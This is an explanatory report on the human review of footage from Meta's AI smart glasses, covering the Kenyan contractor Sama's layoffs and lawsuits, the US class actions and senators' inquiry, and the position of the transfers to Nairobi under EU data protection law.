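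Kenya's government wants to attract outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that it has effectively taken Meta's side. According to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), a lawsuit involving one of Meta's contractors became a matter that went as far as the president. In late 2025, according to Fairwork, Parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it.

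### 1,108 redundancies

Grace says the Meta work stopped on the day of the Swedish investigation. Around midnight, she says, Meta "had cleared all the queues", and the annotators received no more work. According to MyJoyOnline, Meta told the BBC it had paused its work with Sama "last month" while it looked into the claims. Meta was responding to news of the April redundancies, so it probably meant March, which roughly matches Grace's account. It is unclear what Grace did on her night shifts in April if the queues were empty. Meta may have resumed some work, or staff may have kept coming in with little to do.

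*Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (Kimani, 2026) reported that Sama announced on 16 April that Meta had given formal notice to end the contract and that talks to save the jobs had failed. The redundancy notice covered 1,108 employees. Most of them, but not all, worked on the Meta contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Fairwork had counted over 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya the year before, so the company was cutting about a third of its staff there. The BBC's report on 30 April brought the story to a much wider audience.

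Accounts of the notice period differ. The Next Web reports that workers were given six days' notice. One of the 30 workers now suing says Sama dismissed him on 30 April, two weeks after the announcement. Both accounts could be right if Sama let people go in stages.

Either period is shorter than a month. Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act entitles a worker made redundant to at least a month's notice or a month's pay instead, plus severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Sama said it was complying with that section, so it may have paid workers for the missing weeks. For someone earning 30,000 shillings a month after ten full years, the minimum severance would be about 150,000 shillings, or $1,150. But a worker with gaps between contracts might have trouble getting all their years counted.

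What the workers received is not publicly known. Sama promised to support them "with care and respect". Grace said "the only thing that they offered us was wellness", meaning access to counsellors. If she meant this literally, Sama broke the law, but she may have meant help beyond the legal minimum.

The workers also lost their jobs all at once, which probably made it harder to find new ones. In the Nairobi trial, people who had left Sama still reported higher earnings than the comparison group, but they had left one at a time. Vota points out that nobody had studied what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month.

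### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta told the BBC it ended the work because Sama does not "meet our standards". Meta declined to specify which standards or when it had assessed them, according to The Next Web. Sama rejected the claim, saying that "at no point were we notified of any failure". Two weeks earlier, Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, had presented the loss of the contract as routine, saying that "client programs evolve", according to Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026).

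Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement has a different explanation. He told the BBC that Meta did not want workers talking about human review and that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Wambalo, who is also a petitioner in the continuing legal action over content moderation, had spoken with people who worked on the glasses contract. He offered no document or admission to support his belief about Meta's motive. Meta has not addressed the allegation.

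| Explanation | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sama fell short of Meta's standards | Meta's statement | Meta named no standard, and Sama says it received no warning |
| Meta's needs changed | Alwala's remark in April | Meta itself gave a different reason |
| Meta punished workers for speaking | The timing, Wambalo's view and Grace's account | None of it comes from anyone who took part in Meta's decision |

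Grace says staff heard that the contract had ended "because of the exposé from the Swedish journalists". She also describes a search for whoever had talked to the reporters, and a warning: "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". The threat is evidence of how managers in Nairobi reacted, but Meta may not have known about it. The explanation for the contract's end is second-hand, and Sama's managers had a reason to blame journalists for the loss of their largest client.

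The investigation nevertheless very likely led to the end of the contract. Meta has said that it paused the work to look into the claims, and the work apparently never fully resumed. Timing alone would not establish the link, because companies end contracts for many reasons and Meta might have made the decision months earlier. The dispute is over whether Meta objected to something Sama did with the footage, to workers describing the footage to reporters, or to the bad publicity.

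Meta's explanation and Wambalo's may describe the same thing. If the contract required Sama to keep its staff from discussing the footage, Meta could see more than 30 interviews with journalists as a serious failure to meet its standards, and Wambalo would be right that the standard was secrecy. Meta's concern about confidentiality would be fair, since wearers would not want reviewers to discuss their clips, but in the published accounts the workers described scenes without naming anyone in them.

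Other possible failings fit the facts less well. Sama can hardly be blamed for the intimate material in the queue, because Meta chose what to send and says it filtered the pictures first. Sama's treatment of its workers was open to criticism, as Fairwork's score shows, but Meta had stayed with the company through years of lawsuits over it. An undisclosed security breach would fit, although Sama has denied failings in security as well as quality.

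Meta's termination notice and its records from March would probably show whether it ended the contract in retaliation. Until they become public, that explanation is plausible but unproven. The moderators made a similar allegation in 2023, that Sama had dismissed them for organising. This makes the newer allegation easier to believe, but the courts have not ruled on the older one either.

Whatever the motive, most of the people who lost their jobs had done nothing to cause it. The number of people the newspapers interviewed was about 3% of the number who received redundancy notices. Annotators at other companies will have noticed that people who gave no interviews lost their jobs, and some will be more reluctant to talk to reporters as a result.

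### After Sama

Meta has not publicly named the firms that now review pictures from the glasses, so outsiders cannot check how the new reviewers are paid, which country they work in or whether they see the same kind of material. Many companies could be doing the work. Arends reports that SOMO, a Dutch research centre, found almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, and at least 30 that work as intermediaries for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia.

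In August 2026, Muthoni reported on a lawsuit by 30 former workers, the first known attempt by people from the glasses project to hold Meta responsible in court. A man identified in the court papers as MAE says Sama made him sign a confidentiality agreement after he protested about sexual material, and that he had no psychological support. He says the glasses work was for a project called "live AI". If that was the Live AI mode, his account would help explain why annotators saw video as well as still pictures.

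The workers want the court to declare the confidentiality agreement void and to find that Meta and Sama violated their rights. Voiding the agreement could matter more to other annotators than the money, because it might allow them to speak under their own names. According to the report, the workers are asking for 3.6 billion shillings in total, or 100 million each, but 30 payments of 100 million come to only 3 billion. MAE says he had worked with Meta since 2017, so his complaints cover much more than the glasses.

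More former workers have since come forward. In November, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reported that over 100 were seeking accountability for conditions they called exploitative. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a campaign group led by the lawyer Mercy Mutemi, has called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group argues that under the present system workers have to pursue the contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work.

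On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama may therefore have little money left to pay workers who win in court. Any compensation could then depend on whether Kenyan judges hold Meta responsible.

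## The class action and Senate inquiry in the United States

Besides the former Sama workers, who are suing over how the companies treated them, American buyers of the glasses are suing over what Meta told them. Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles filed *Bartone v. Meta* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 4 March 2026. Bartone bought her glasses from Meta's website, and Canu bought his at a Sunglass Hut shop. They sued Meta and Luxottica of America, EssilorLuxottica's American arm, on behalf of everyone who bought the glasses in the United States. Their allegations are unproven.

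Bartone and Canu want to pursue the case as a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group. A judge must first certify the class by agreeing that the members' claims are similar enough to try together. Without certification, few claims would remain, because few people would hire a lawyer to recover part of the price of a pair of glasses.

### What the buyers claim

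The original complaint made nine legal claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026).

| Claim | What it means in this case |
|---|---|
| False advertising | The companies used misleading statements to sell the glasses. |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | They advertised a quality, privacy, that the glasses lacked. |
| New Jersey consumer fraud | They deceived buyers or left out important facts, and buyers lost money. |
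| Fraud by misrepresentation | They made statements they knew to be false so that people would buy. |
| Fraud by concealment | They hid human review when they had a duty to disclose it. |
| Negligent misrepresentation | They made false statements without good grounds for believing them. |
| Breach of contract | Privacy was part of the bargain, and they did not deliver it. |
| Breach of implied warranty | The glasses fell short of the basic quality the law presumes in anything sold. |
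| Unjust enrichment | They should not keep money they earned by misleading people. |

The claims overlap, which gives the plaintiffs several chances to win. A jury could reject the fraud claim, which requires proof of what Meta knew, and still accept the negligent misrepresentation claim, which requires only carelessness.

The plaintiffs want damages and restitution, the return of money they paid because of the advertising. They also want an injunction, a court order that could change how the companies market and operate the glasses. To seek an injunction, a plaintiff must face some risk of future harm, which is presumably why Bartone and Canu, who say they feel deceived, also say they would buy the glasses again if the privacy claims were true.

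### The price of a broken promise

The buyers argue that they lost money on the purchase because they paid extra for privacy and did not get it. Under this theory, they do not have to show that anyone in Nairobi watched them. The *Bartone v. Meta and Luxottica* first amended complaint (2026), filed on 26 March with 17 more plaintiffs, compares the glasses to encrypted messaging services and Apple's products, which it claims people pay more for because they trust them with their data.

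If, hypothetically, buyers paid $300 for glasses they would have valued at $280 had they known about human review, each lost $20, and the loss across two million pairs would be $40 million. Experts in such cases often estimate the difference in value with surveys in which people choose between versions of a product at different prices.

The plaintiffs have to prove three things: a misleading statement, reliance on it and a loss. Meta's terms bear on each of them differently.

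Whether the slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you" was misleading depends on how a reasonable buyer would understand it, and on whether Meta can use its terms to correct the impression. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company cannot fix a misleading claim on the front of a box with the ingredient list on the side. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), it held that buyers can be expected to check the back if the front is merely ambiguous. Meta will want a judge to find "designed for privacy" ambiguous, or too vague to be a factual claim. But a clause two documents away from the slogan is harder to find than the label on the back of a shampoo bottle. The plaintiffs can also point to a more specific sentence, "You're in control of your data and content." In March, American wearers who used the camera with the assistant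 could not refuse human review.

To show reliance, the plaintiffs all say they saw the privacy advertising and believed it. Their lawyers also stress that the campaign was uniform, because California courts can infer that a whole class relied on a claim if everyone saw it and it mattered to the purchase. Meta's terms are a weaker defense on this point because most people accept them while setting up the glasses, after paying. Meta could answer that it published the terms beforehand and that unhappy buyers could have returned the glasses.

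Proving financial loss may be the plaintiffs' weakest point. They cite a finding that 94% of American iPhone users refused tracking when Apple asked them, but refusing cost those users nothing, so the figure does not show that people pay for privacy. The lawyers also note that sales tripled in 2025 while Meta was promoting privacy, but Meta was promoting other things that year too, including new models. Yana Hart, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said in Clarkson Law Firm's *Meta AI Glasses Class Action Lawsuit Filed* (2026) that Meta knew consumers "would never buy these glasses if they knew the truth". The human review was widely reported in March, yet EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables was 21% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. These sales figures are awkward for the plaintiffs, although some buyers will have missed the news and the plaintiffs need to prove only that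 people would have paid less.

### From buyers to users

The March amendment added a second group, people who used the glasses, whether or not they bought them. They allege that Meta intercepted recordings of their private moments and passed them to contractors, so their claims depend heavily on whether Meta collected and shared their own recordings. The lawyers allege "on information and belief" that Meta sent Bartone's recordings to annotators at Sama, which means that the plaintiff believes this but cannot yet show it. No plaintiff is known to have identified a clip of their own that a reviewer watched.

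Meta's terms are also a better defence against users than against buyers, since users have normally accepted them before the assistant takes its first picture. That leaves the question of how far their acceptance goes. Federal judges in California have recently reached different results in other privacy suits against Meta. In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed a case about data from food bank websites, partly because the plaintiffs had Facebook and Instagram accounts and the privacy policy covered the conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026). In May, most of the claims survived in a case about Meta's tracking of Android users' browsing. At an earlier hearing, the judge had asked whether social expectations limit consent, using the example of a friend who has permission to borrow her clothes. The discussion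 included underwear, according to the headline of Law360's *In re Meta Android Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs in *Bartone* would similarly argue that a wearer who lets Meta analyse a picture has not agreed to everything Meta might do with it.

Other plaintiffs rely on wiretapping law. Peter Canady's complaint, *Canady v. Meta and Luxottica* (2026), invokes the federal Wiretap Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which prohibit intercepting or recording certain communications without consent. These laws could cost Meta far more than a refund. The California law sets damages at $5,000 per violation, 250 times the $20 in the example above, even if the victim lost no money.

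Accidental activations are probably the plaintiffs' best facts under the wiretap laws. Meta can argue that someone who says "Hey Meta" is talking to Meta, and that a party to a conversation is not eavesdropping on it, but this argument fails if the wearer never addressed the assistant. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that a wearer filed a separate proposed class action in October, alleging that his glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said the trigger words. Other owners had made similar complaints online that month after a software update. Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause, according to *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026).

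### Nine suits in sixteen days

By 19 March, plaintiffs had filed at least eight more suits over the glasses. Seven went to the same federal court, and Tim Burman filed his in a California state court in Los Angeles (*Burman v. Meta Platforms*, 2026). Most of the suits are against Meta and Luxottica, but the plaintiffs in *Kosari v. Meta* (2026), *Stearns v. Meta, Samasource and Luxottica* (2026) and *Beltran et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc.* (2026) also sued Sama. Sama is winding down, so any records it kept of the clips its staff handled could be more useful to the plaintiffs than a claim on its money, if someone preserves them.

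The federal suits appear to have at least partly merged. The version of *Bartone* filed on 31 August brings together dozens of consumers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. Hong describes Ryan Clarkson, whose firm filed the original case, as co-lead counsel, a role that judges usually assign when they combine related suits. The defendants in this version are Meta and Luxottica, according to the MLex legal news report *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026).

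Press reports don't make clear how many cases there were after that. In September, MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reported that more than 70 users were suing over intimate footage. A few days later, *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) described a suit that combines wiretap and product-defect claims and runs to 230 pages, compared with 39 for the original March complaint. Both descriptions would fit the August complaint, but either could refer to a separate case.

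### The people who accepted nothing

The most significant change in the amended *Bartone* complaint of 31 August was a new class of bystanders, people the glasses recorded who had not bought or used them. The *Levian v. Meta and Luxottica* complaint (2026) had already mentioned bystanders in March, but the amended *Bartone* complaint makes claims on their behalf. It also alleges that the footage included children being bathed or changed, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026).

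Bystanders paid nothing for the glasses, so they cannot claim that Meta's advertising persuaded them to overpay, and must base their claim on privacy. But they never accepted Meta's terms for the glasses, which is the biggest problem for buyers and users.

Meta could still argue that many bystanders implicitly agreed to be recorded, for example by chatting with a friend whose glasses were plainly filming. The lawyers answer that such a person "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", or to having people overseas inspect the recording, because Meta never told bystanders that this could happen. This is a good argument, because people agree to things for particular purposes. It works best in private settings, since someone crossing a busy square has a much weaker claim to control who sees them.

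Meta may also try the argument that succeeded in the food bank case, because many bystanders have Facebook or Instagram accounts and have accepted Meta's general privacy policy. It would then have to persuade a judge that a person who agrees to a social network's terms has also agreed to pictures taken in their own bedroom by someone else's glasses.

The wiretap laws give bystanders uneven protection. Federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, so the wearer's consent may be enough, while California requires everyone's consent for confidential conversations. Both rules protect communications, so they would do little for the woman in the bedside-table clip if she undressed in silence. A more natural claim for her would be intrusion upon seclusion, which covers deliberate and highly offensive intrusions into a person's private life. Meta would probably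 reply that the intrusion came from her husband's glasses and that the company did not mean to film her.

Proof is a bigger obstacle than any of this. A bystander would have to show that a pair of glasses recorded them, that the picture went to Meta and, for the most serious harm, that a person looked at it. Bystanders usually don't know who was wearing the glasses. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers see one in every thousand pictures sent to the assistant. A wearer who has asked 500 visual questions then has about a 39% chance that a reviewer saw at least one picture (1 − 0.999^500), while a bystander who appears in two pictures has about a 0.2% chance of being seen.

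That gap could decide the case because the US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that every member of a class must have suffered concrete harm to recover damages. The case concerned credit files that wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists, and people whose files had never gone to a third party received no damages. Meta could argue that bystanders whose pictures no reviewer opened are in the same position. The plaintiffs could respond that Meta is a third party, and that it intruded when it received and stored a picture of someone undressing.

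Only Meta is likely to have records that would show who appears in which footage. The plaintiffs can demand those records if the case reaches discovery. But Meta says it blurs faces before review, and finding a particular bystander in the remaining footage might require face recognition or another round of human review.

### Meta's defence and the state of the case

Meta told Hong in September that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them. Its main defence, which it has given journalists since March, is that it discloses human review in its terms, filters the data first and does what many other companies do.

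Meta came closest to denying the workers' accounts when it said, according to Barnes & Thornburg, that Sama was "not aware of workflows" in which staff reviewed sexual or objectionable content, or in which faces remained consistently unblurred. The wording is narrow. A workflow is an established process, and workers could come across sexual content while labelling furniture without being assigned to review it. "Consistently" likewise allows for a filter that sometimes fails. Meta was also passing on Sama's assurance rather than reporting a check of its own, and weeks later it dropped Sama for failing to meet its standards.

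The case is before Judge Edward M. Chen, and a first case management conference, a meeting to set the timetable, was scheduled for June. That month, Open Class Actions' *Meta Ray-Ban & Oakley AI Glasses Privacy Class Action* noted that he had not certified a class and that there was no settlement for buyers to claim from. No ruling on the merits had been reported by early December.

Defendants in Meta's position usually ask the judge to dismiss the case before they have to hand over evidence. To decide, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and considers whether the alleged conduct would break the law. If some claims survive, that would not mean anyone had proved what happened in Nairobi, though newspapers may well report it as a defeat for Meta.

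### The senators' letter

On 29 October, Democratic senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about covert filming with the glasses and human review of the footage. Markey had already questioned Meta about face recognition in the glasses in a letter of 17 March (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

The senators asked what safeguards Meta has against capturing and disclosing intimate images without consent, and which images it uses to train AI. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) reported that they also asked whether people can have data about them deleted. They asked what Meta did before it put the glasses on sale, including whether it studied their potential for voyeurism and carried out detailed human rights checks. According to Yildirim, the senators wrote that Meta had identified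 risks to bystanders before the 2021 launch. If Meta's answers confirm this, they would help the plaintiffs show that it knew about the danger, though knowing that the glasses can film strangers would not prove it knew that contractors were watching people undress.

Wyden and Markey object to showing strangers' intimate moments to contractors for AI training, but not to human review "to fulfill a service knowingly requested by the person depicted." The distinction is sensible, but little of Meta's review fits the exception, because its reviewers see a picture only after the assistant has answered, and the person depicted is usually not the wearer who asked. The senators also object to storage, because the longer Meta keeps an intimate picture, the longer someone can leak or misuse it.

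The senators relied on press reports for their account of what annotators saw, which they qualified with "reportedly", and their letter added no new evidence about the footage. Both senators belong to the minority party and cannot force Meta to reply, because a subpoena would need the support of a committee. The inquiry is valuable for its questions, several of which Meta has avoided since February.

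Meta had until 25 November to answer the senators' letter, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). No reply was public by early December. Meta has good reason to be guarded, because the plaintiffs' lawyers will read anything it tells the senators.

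## European data protection law and the transfer of footage to Kenya

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives anyone identifiable in the glasses' footage legal rights over it, even if they never bought the glasses or accepted Meta's terms. A company needs a legal basis to use their data, must inform them, and must keep the data protected when it leaves the EU. Bystanders in the American lawsuit have to rely on wiretap and privacy laws that fit their situation badly. But nobody outside the companies has established whether footage of people in Europe reached Nairobi, and if none did, the GDPR has little bearing on what the annotators saw.

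### Did European footage reach Nairobi?

When the Swedish newspapers asked, Meta did not say whether Sama receives footage from EU users. Some later coverage nevertheless treats the matter as settled. Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* says reports indicated that Sama had received personal data from EU users. *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*, a post by Kenya's bloggers' association, BAKE, describes footage "collected the world over". Both rely on the Swedish investigation, which traced data from the reporters' phone to Meta's servers but not from there to Sama.

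Several facts suggest that some European pictures reached Kenya. Opticians were selling the glasses across the Nordic countries, and Meta began introducing visual queries in the EU in 2025. Meta's privacy policy, as quoted by The Decoder, provides for worldwide transfers because "Meta is a company that operates globally". Meta's standard answer about contractors also makes no exception for Europe.

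The evidence is weaker for video. If the bedside-table clip came from Live AI, it was probably North American, since the feature was available in the United States and Canada, according to UploadVR. Workers need to read Swedish to rate an answer to a Swedish question, but not to draw boxes around objects in Swedish footage. Meta's European policy of excluding pictures from the data it uses to improve products took effect too late to settle the matter. The workers' descriptions are little help, because Swedish and American bathrooms look much alike.

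Reviewers somewhere probably saw still pictures from Europe. It is much less certain that those reviewers were in Nairobi, or that any of the intimate scenes came from Europe.

### Who answers for a clip from a Swedish bedroom

Suppose a woman in Malmö films her bedroom with the glasses and sends the clip to Meta AI to ask where a wardrobe would fit. Her partner walks through the frame, undressing. Meta keeps the clip, and an annotator in Nairobi draws boxes around the furniture.

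Article 4 of the GDPR distinguishes the controller from the processor, which handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Under its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), these roles depend on what each company actually does. Meta is the controller because it decides which clips to keep and what to use them for. In the EU, it normally fills this role through its Irish subsidiary. Sama labels the clips on Meta's instructions, so it is a processor.

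Meta therefore can't pass responsibility for the clip to Sama. Article 28 requires Meta to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and to bind it by contract to follow documented instructions and keep the data confidential and secure. When the work ends, the processor must delete or return the data. Sama has lost the contract and is winding down, so Meta should be able to show that Sama has no copies left. That may be easy if, as Grace said, everything was on Meta's software.

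The GDPR does not apply to people acting in a purely personal or household capacity (Article 2(2)(c)), which should cover the woman filming her own bedroom. The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly, but two cases in which it refused to apply it were very different from asking an assistant about a wardrobe. One involved a woman who wrote about her colleagues on a public website (*Lindqvist*, 2003), and the other a man whose home security camera also covered the street (*Ryneš*, 2014).

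Meta, however, cannot rely on the exemption, because it covers only natural persons. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The partner therefore has rights against Meta under the GDPR, but probably none against the woman who filmed him.

### A legal basis for human review

Article 6 lists the permitted reasons for using personal data. Meta can argue that it needs the woman's clip to answer her question, as its contract with her requires. It has no such contract with her partner, and showing the clip to an annotator later serves a different purpose, which is to improve the product. The realistic legal bases for that purpose are consent and legitimate interest.

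Consent must be freely given, specific and informed. The partner was never asked for it. In March 2026 a wearer could not use the camera with the assistant without accepting human review, so it is hard to describe her acceptance as free or specific. The setting Meta introduced in September doesn't solve this, because it is on by default, and the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not consent.

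Meta would do better to rely on legitimate interest, which requires no consent but has to pass three tests:

- Meta must have a lawful interest. Correcting an assistant that misreads medicine labels for blind people easily qualifies.
- The review must be necessary, meaning that Meta could not reasonably achieve the same result in a less intrusive way. This is harder to show, because paid volunteers or a filter for nudity could replace much of it.
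- The interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the people filmed, including what they could reasonably expect.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could justify the scale on which Meta combined data about Facebook users, partly because the users could not reasonably expect it. That case did not involve labelling pictures, so a court could distinguish it. Meta has a respectable argument that product improvement justifies labelling a picture of a restaurant menu, but the same argument is very poor for the clip of the partner undressing. He also cannot use his right to object under Article 21 if he doesn't know the clip exists.

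Some of what the annotators described also belongs to the special categories in Article 9, such as data about health, political opinions, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may use such data only under specific exceptions, which do not include legitimate interest.

| What the annotator sees or reads | Likely status under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| A couple having sex | Special category, as data about sex life |
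| A wearer watching pornography | Probably special category, if the wearer is identifiable |
| A person undressing | Disputed, because the list does not include nudity |
| A wearer discussing a protest they joined | Probably special category, as data revealing political opinions |
| A wearer discussing a crime they committed | Probably subject to the separate limits in Article 10 |
| A bank card | Ordinary personal data, though a leak could be costly |

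In 2019 the EDPB advised that video of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, and that the purpose of the processing matters. Meta could make the same argument about the partner, since the annotator was labelling the furniture. The Court of Justice has since taken a broader view. It held in 2022 that publishing a spouse's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and in *Bundeskartellamt* that one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the prohibition on processing special category data if a company collects everything together. Under these rulings, a clip of two men in their bedroom is probably special category data, whatever the annotator was labelling.

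If Article 9 applies, the obvious exception is explicit consent. Meta would need it from both people in the clip, and the woman cannot give it for her partner.

### What Meta had to tell the couple

Article 13 entitles the wearer to be told why and on what legal basis her data is processed, who will receive it, whether it will leave the EU and with what safeguards, and how long the company will keep it. Article 12 requires this information to be concise and easy to understand. Meta may name categories of recipients instead of individual companies, so it may not have had to name Sama. But the words "in some cases", in terms two documents away from the advertising, give a wearer little information about something she would very much want to know.

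Whether and when Meta must inform the partner depends on how it obtained his data. If the data came directly from him, Article 13 applies and Meta must inform him when it collects the data. If it came from someone else, Article 14 applies, and Meta has up to a month to inform him, unless doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Meta would prefer Article 14 because it doesn't know who he is.

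In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, and Stockholm's public transport company over body cameras worn by ticket inspectors. The court held that such a camera collects data directly from the person it films, so Article 13 of the GDPR applies. The company can put the most important information on a sign and the rest somewhere easily accessible. Meta can argue that its glasses are different because the inspectors worked for the transport company, while the wearer is a private customer acting for herself. That difference is real, but the camera still gets the partner's image in the same way. If the ruling extends to the glasses, the capture LED is not enough, because even when lit it shows only that a camera is on, not who will see the picture or why.

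Meta might also argue that a clip with blurred faces no longer contains personal data. In a 2025 case about an EU banking authority, the Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But it held that the organization collecting the data must still tell people who the recipients are. Meta has the original clip and the wearer's account, and blurring sometimes fails.

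Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. An annotator labelling a wardrobe doesn't need to see the partner in the same clip. Meta could crop the partner out, discard the clip or use one of the many other bedroom clips it presumably has. Showing the partner would be easier to justify if the assistant had to describe a person. Article 25 requires companies to build such protections into the product from the start, and Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before high-risk processing.

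### When looking at a screen counts as a transfer

Articles 44 to 50 of the GDPR govern transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The GDPR doesn't define "transfer", so the European Data Protection Board set out three conditions that a transfer must meet. The exporter must be subject to the GDPR for the processing in question. It must send the data, or make it available, to a separate controller or processor. The recipient must be in a country outside the area.

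Making data available includes remote access, even if it consists only of "displaying personal data on a screen". One of the EDPB's examples of a transfer is a company outside the EU viewing data stored inside it to provide technical support. The same applies when an annotator in Nairobi opens a clip on a server in Luleå. The newspapers' finding that the app contacted Swedish servers is therefore no defence, even if the file never left Sweden.

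The table applies these rules to the Malmö clip.

| What happens | Transfer? | What Meta needs |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer sends the clip to Meta | No, because she is a private person, not an exporter | Compliance with the rest of the GDPR |
| Meta's Irish company passes it to the American parent | Yes | The 2023 adequacy decision for certified American companies, or another safeguard |
| Meta's Irish company lets Sama view it in Nairobi | Yes | Standard contractual clauses or another safeguard |
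| The American parent lets Sama view it in Nairobi | Yes, as an onward transfer | Protection that continues in Kenya |
| An employee of the Irish company views it on a trip to Nairobi | No, because the employee is part of the company | Compliance with the rest of the GDPR, including on security |

These rules would still apply if Meta's American company collected the clip directly from the wearer. In an EDPB example, a foreign online shop takes an order from a customer in Italy. The order is not a transfer, but the shop makes one when it sends her details to a processor outside the European Economic Area.

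The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision under Article 45, a European Commission finding that a country protects personal data well enough. Kenya had no such decision when Sama's annotators were working on footage from the glasses. Without one, companies usually use standard contractual clauses under Article 46, which the Commission has written and the parties may not weaken. The people in the footage can enforce many of these clauses even though they didn't sign the contract.

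In *Schrems II* (2020), which concerned Facebook's transfers to the United States, the Court of Justice held that exporters relying on a contract must also check whether the law and practice of the destination country allow the recipient to comply with it. The data must receive protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. For Kenya, Meta would have had to examine when the police and intelligence services can demand data, and whether a Swede could challenge those demands in court. If protection fell short, Meta would have had to add its own safeguards or stop the transfer.

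Encryption, the usual extra measure, doesn't work here because annotators have to see the footage to label it. Meta can limit what annotators copy, and Sama's phone ban and office cameras count in its favour, but these measures protect better against a dishonest employee than against a government order. Companies rarely publish these assessments, so outsiders do not know what Meta concluded about Kenya. The Kenyan authorities probably had little interest in footage of Swedish bedrooms, so the assessment may well be easier to pass than the tests on consent and special categories of data.

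### Where the lawyers and Meta disagree

Petra Wierup, a lawyer at IMY, told the Swedish newspapers that if Meta is the controller, the GDPR's protection must extend to subcontractors outside the EU and cannot be weaker there. An unnamed Meta executive in Europe told them that where the servers are matters little as long as the protection is equivalent. The two statements are compatible, since the GDPR does not require companies to store data in Europe.

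The executive's remark is incomplete because, under the EDPB's guidelines, where a person views the data matters as much as where the server is. The executive also assumes that data protection in Kenya is equivalent to the EU's. Without an adequacy decision, Meta, as the exporter, must prove this.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Vienna privacy group noyb, which has brought many cases against Meta, raises a more basic objection. "If this happens in Europe", she told the newspapers, "both transparency and a legal basis for the processing are lacking". She thinks AI training should require explicit consent, because users in practice lose control of their material once it has been used to train a model. Her objection would still apply if the annotator worked in Stockholm, so even a perfect transfer contract would not resolve it.

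The main disagreement is between Sardeli and Meta, over consent. Meta offers Europeans a form for objecting to AI training. This fits the legal basis of legitimate interest, under which people are included until they object. Sardeli wants Meta to get their consent first. Her view is much stronger for intimate footage, because Article 9 of the GDPR probably requires explicit consent anyway. For a picture of a menu, she is asking for more than the GDPR clearly requires. Proposed changes to the GDPR could favour Meta's position.

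### Two and a half years of adequacy talks

The EU and Kenya opened talks on adequacy on 7 May 2024, according to an EU text reproduced in 1848's *EU and Kenya strengthen partnership*. The talks had produced no result when the Swedish investigation came out. On 16 November 2026, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, and Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, issued a statement on their progress towards an arrangement that would be the first of its kind between the EU and an African country (McGrath and Kassait (2026), in *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath*). A week later, the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue* confirmed that the technical negotiations had ended positively and that both sides would begin the formal steps towards adoption.

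Kenya therefore still has no adequacy decision. Before adopting one, the Commission has to publish a draft, obtain the EDPB's opinion and get the member states' approval. South Korea's decision took six months from draft to adoption in 2021, so at that pace Kenya's would be adopted in mid-2027 at the earliest.

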